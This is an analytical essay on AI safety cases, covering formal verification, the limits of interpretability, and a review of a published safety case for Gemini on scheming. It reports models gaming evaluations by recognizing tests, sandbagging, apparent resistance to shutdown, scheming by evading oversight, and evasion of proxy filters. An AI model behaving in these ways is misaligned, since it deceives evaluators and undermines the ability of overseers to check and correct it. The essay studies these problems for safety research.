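*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes much stronger evidence for the most capable systems, in the form of a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Without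 a world model, a proof can cover a system's outputs but not the effects of those outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide this. In one of their examples, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is a little generous, since the 3/n rule for samples without failures puts the upper limit at about three failures per million miles at 95% confidence. They also raise a more serious problem, which is that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars, and the test results would then no longer apply.

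"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on a scale from 0, for no guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read and check. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer knows how much of the possible behavior the checks have not yet covered. Level 9 requires a proved limit on the probability of failure. A compact proof, which derives a minimum accuracy from a network's weights, would meet that standard for a specification about accuracy on a stated distribution. A feature dictionary with a low reconstruction error would not meet it, because a low error does not limit how much the remaining error can affect behavior.

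The guarantee also depends on the world model. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps according to that model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so an agent that takes many steps needs an extremely accurate world model.

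Critics may doubt that anyone could build an accurate world model, since the world contains billions of unpredictable people. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. This is not fully convincing, because a safety argument needs a world model that people can audit, and the dangerous system's predictions might come from a network that nobody can read or check. More convincingly, they suggest that the world model need not predict people at all. It can list everything a person might do, and the verifier can check the specification for each possibility. But a broad list will include misuse of harmless answers, and the proof may then fail for almost any useful system.

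Dalrymple and colleagues' approach does not necessarily require anyone to understand the AI system. For example, if a language model translates a program from one programming language to another, a verifier can check that the two programs do the same thing, regardless of how the model produced the translation. They also include a proposal to extract a network's algorithm as code, verify the code, and run it in place of the network. Neither method requires a bound on how closely a description matches a network.

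The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has supported this work since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI program. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper." By late 2025, AI was progressing faster than the program's designers had expected. Dalrymple, then the program's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the abilities ARIA had planned to develop in specialized ones.

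The program therefore moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a revised plan for the program, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now concentrates on using AI to produce verified software, hardware and control systems, starting with cybersecurity. This goal is more achievable, but meeting it would mostly protect society from attacks and faulty code, and would not certify the language models that write the code.

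Ammann also points out that when a regulator receives a proof from another organization, the regulator needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system being deployed. If the proof verifies a neural network through a simpler description, that reason would have to include an agreement bound between the description and the network.

### Can anyone specify harm?

A common objection to formal guarantees is that nobody can define harm precisely enough to prove its absence. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. For example, specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice causes harm depends on the person's health, finances, plans and many other facts. One could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require interpretability methods that can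 reliably read the model's beliefs. Even then, people would disagree about borderline cases.

Narrower safety claims avoid most of these difficulties. Suppose a model reviews insurance claims and must answer "approve" or "refer". A few lines of code can replace any other answer with "refer", so the whole system gives a permitted answer on every input, whatever the network does. But this guarantees only the format of the answer, and a system that approved every fraudulent claim would satisfy it.

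| Claim | What the specification has to define | What a check would need |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer is "approve" or "refer" | the two permitted answers | a short program that checks each answer |
| A DNA synthesizer never makes a listed pathogen | the list, and which sequences count as a match | a proof about the machine's software, and hardware that resists tampering |
| A chatbot never gives advice that causes harm | harm, causation and the user's situation | a detailed model of the world |
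| A chatbot never deceives its users | belief, intent to mislead and what counts as misleading | a reliable way to read the model's beliefs and aims |

The second row is one of several narrow specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with. Claims lower in the table are closer to what the public wants to know about a chatbot, but they are much harder to state and check.

A developer can make a broad claim checkable by replacing it with a proxy that is easier to measure and usually goes along with it. For example, a developer might forbid a list of dangerous phrases. But if training rewards a model for being helpful while avoiding those phrases, the model can learn to give the same dangerous instructions in other words. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may stop tracking harm once a system is optimized against it.

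Alternatively, an analyst could use a second neural network, a harm classifier, to define harm, and then try to prove that it would label every answer the chatbot gives as harmless. The proof would not rule out harmful answers that the classifier mislabels. To draw a conclusion about harm itself, the analyst would also need a limit on the classifier's errors, and people would have to agree on which answers count as errors.

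Defenders of formal guarantees reply that training and testing need a definition too, because both require some way to tell good behavior from bad. That is true, but a tester can ask people to judge each transcript, whereas a proof needs a definition that settles every possible case in advance. The objection therefore succeeds against a general certificate of harmlessness, at least for now, but it does not apply to the DNA synthesizer or the insurance system.

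A narrow guarantee can still support a broader claim as part of a safety case. A proof that a synthesizer never makes a listed pathogen is evidence that it won't help start an epidemic, provided the list includes the pathogens that could start one. Biologists would have to support that assumption with separate evidence.

### How much to expect from interpretability

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hopes to use interpretability as a general test for problems in models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the goal as a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would use such scans when testing and deploying their most capable models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

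A scan of this kind would be a screening test, which is less than a guarantee. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a scan finds 90% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

That is a large improvement, but a 2.4% chance could still be far too high if the hidden goal might lead to a catastrophe. The 90% figure would also need evidence. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Developers can use exercises like this to estimate a detection rate, but flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

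Amodei's figures suggest how incomplete the scans were in 2025. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. In that case, 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, expects less. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) points out that the best interpretability tools also make errors. He thinks people give these errors too little weight, compared with the flaws of behavioral tests, when they make the popular argument that a deceptive model could easily fake its behavior but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. The hardest part is proving that a model has no mechanism for deception, because researchers who find none may simply have missed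 it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

A reader of the post suggested that researchers who understand 99.9% of a model could get around this by running only that part, leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. They would then be deploying the description itself, as developers do with decision trees. A reply pointed out that a readable reconstruction can still contain things nobody understands, for example in the exact strengths of its features or in features whose labels are slightly wrong. The reduced model would therefore need its own safety argument.

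Nanda still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one of several imperfect safeguards, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Suppose behavioral tests miss 10% of serious problems and an interpretability method misses 50%. If their misses are independent, only 5% of serious problems get past both, but if the interpretability method misses everything the tests miss, the figure stays at 10%. A safety case that relies on several methods therefore needs an argument that they fail for different reasons. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes a later interview in which Nanda no longer expected interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive.

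Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has changed its work accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team stopped aiming for a nearly complete account of how networks work. Feature dictionaries still had large errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools. The team now chooses practical safety problems, tries the simplest method first, and measures whether it helps.

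It also proposes judging more ambitious research by its success on practical tasks instead of by approximation error. That is sensible for finding and fixing problems, but it would not work for certificates, because the transfer argument needs a proven bound on approximation error.

Other researchers want to keep formal proof but give up on covering all inputs. They consider it hopeless to prove that a language model will never produce harmful text, and would use interpretability for debugging. An engineer would trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism, and prove that the change removes the failure on a limited set of inputs without breaking anything else on those inputs. Similarly, software engineers can prove that a particular routine in a web browser never writes to the wrong part of memory, even though they can't prove that the browser will never crash.

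Interpretability adds more to this plan when the limited set is large. If a prompt has three blanks and 50 words can fill each one, there are 125,000 prompts, and a developer can run the model on all of them. With ten blanks there are about 10¹⁷ prompts, too many to run, so a proof based on the model's structure would be very valuable. The agreement proofs of Hadad and colleagues also cover limited sets, but those sets are tiny regions around a few images in small classifiers. For language models, the debugging plan is still mostly a research goal.

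### What developers have done with internal evidence

In 2025, Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, using evidence from the model's internals. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognizing a test. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%.

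This finding was important for a safety case because a developer could no longer cite the 0% score as evidence that the model would behave well when it didn't suspect a test. But the 8% figure doesn't establish how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Changing a model's activations can have side effects, so the intervention itself might have caused some of the misbehavior. The intervention also only partially suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher.

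Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's Gemini models sometimes behaved worse when they recognized an evaluation, because they took it for a test of strategic ability. An auditor therefore can't correct test scores by a fixed amount on the assumption that they are always too optimistic.

The Claude audit did not need a global description. The direction came from comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as directions from sparse autoencoders. According to Shah and Farquhar, Google DeepMind now uses probes to help protect Gemini against misuse. A probe can support the claim that a system catches a certain share of harmful requests of a known kind. As with any classifier, that share may fall when attackers use new methods.

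Google DeepMind also investigates individual cases of suspicious behavior, a practice it calls model forensics. In one case, a model appeared to resist being shut down, but the investigation traced its behavior to ambiguous instructions. Such a finding can remove a defeater from a safety case by giving a harmless explanation for an alarming incident. It covers that incident and perhaps others like it, but it can't establish that the model would never resist being shut down.

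The company's risk assessment for Gemini 3 Pro also drew on evidence about misalignment from tests of whether the model could act covertly and reason about its own situation, and from an analysis of how readable its *chain of thought* is, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This text is easier to check than activations, and Google DeepMind's researchers argue that a model has to write down much of its reasoning to succeed at difficult tasks. But the text doesn't always reflect the computation that produced the answer, and future models may reason without writing anything readable. Preparing for that possibility is now one of the interpretability team's main goals.

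In all these examples, internal evidence supported claims about particular tests, kinds of request or incidents. None used a description of the whole model to bound what it could do on untested inputs.

### An outside review of a scheming safety case

Google DeepMind has also published a full safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause such harm: *stealth*, or getting around oversight at the level of the most skilled people, and basic *situational awareness*, or understanding itself and its deployment. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, so Google DeepMind concludes that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

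*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports on a search for weaknesses in this argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised the safety case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but they found its main claim too vague to assess. The safety case does not define "severe harm," so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The safety case covers "internal deployment," which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

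The reviewers then questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost it over $460 million. In each case, a single bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone using skill to avoid oversight.

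These examples weaken the safety case's argument but don't refute it. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold. A model trying to cause such a failure might first need to hide its intentions for some time. Still, the safety case assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs, and the reviewers found little evidence for this beyond a comparison with human employees.

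Barrett and colleagues also found that the test results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top-level stealth on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it would lack such stealth in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. Part of the problem is that the safety case doesn't prove that Gemini wasn't *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse on a test than it could.

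The reviewers conclude that behavioral tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes deployment of a model whose workings nobody can see, because the tests measure behavior on specific tasks, while the claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Internal evidence might help most here. If suppressing a model's awareness of being tested raised its score on a stealth test, the original low score would be poor evidence that it lacked the ability. If the score didn't change, that would be mildly reassuring, but the model might recognize tests through some other mechanism the researchers missed.

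Better evidence about the model would fill only some of the gaps the reviewers found. They also wanted evidence about how Google DeepMind develops its models, how its oversight works in practice, and when the safety case expires. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment decisions. Some of the gaps may therefore be outside what a research paper was meant to cover.

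### What audits and decision-makers would need

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* proposes eight requirements for safety audits based on a model's internals. Experts in a field such as medicine would first define the safety property. Technical auditors would then find and validate the circuits behind it. They would translate their findings into the experts' terms and estimate how much the explanation covers. If the developer corrected a problem, the auditors would check that the correction lasted and had no harmful side effects. The paper concludes that current methods fail two of the requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating the findings faithfully while measuring how much the explanation covers.

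A coverage estimate would help reviewers only if they were told what it is a percentage of. Suppose auditors collect 1,000 dangerous answers from a medical model and trace 950 of them to one mechanism. The explanation covers 95% of the known failures. The other 50 must have another cause, so they may remain after the developer repairs that mechanism. The 95% also doesn't account for kinds of failure missing from the collection. Delisle and Tan found that the share of variance a sparse autoencoder explains can be even more misleading.

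For a safety case, the most useful coverage figure would be the share of the model's behavior in deployment that the explanation predicts correctly, with a confidence level. Auditors could estimate this by using the explanation to predict the model's behavior on fresh inputs and counting the mistakes. To extend the claim to inputs an attacker might choose, they would need a worst-case bound. They would have to repeat the work after each significant update to the model, since the old explanation may no longer fit.

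Even a good audit is of little use if the person making the decision doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that AI systems can now write safety cases that look coherent although nobody involved really understands them. Producing a good safety case used to be a sign that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose that developers document separately why the available understanding is good enough for the decision and whether the decision-maker has absorbed it.

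For the first document, developers check whether the argument is consistent, rests on facts, and fits with what outside sources report. They also list every simplification in the argument and explain why each is "true enough" for the decision. A circuit or a feature dictionary would belong on that list, since it always leaves something out. An agreement bound would be one way to show that the description is accurate enough. Without a bound, the developer would have to explain why the omissions are unlikely to matter for this deployment.

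The second document covers the system in its setting, the safety argument, the decision, and how the decision has been framed. For each, the decision-maker has to show that they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also have to record what they don't understand and whether it matters. Someone relying on a global description could, for example, use it to predict the model's behavior on several new inputs, then compare the predictions with the results.

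The researchers tried the method on two cases. One was a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The other was the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. Documenting what people understood also led the researchers to improve the safety argument and the design of the system. They also wrote tests for decision-makers but have not yet tried them on anyone.
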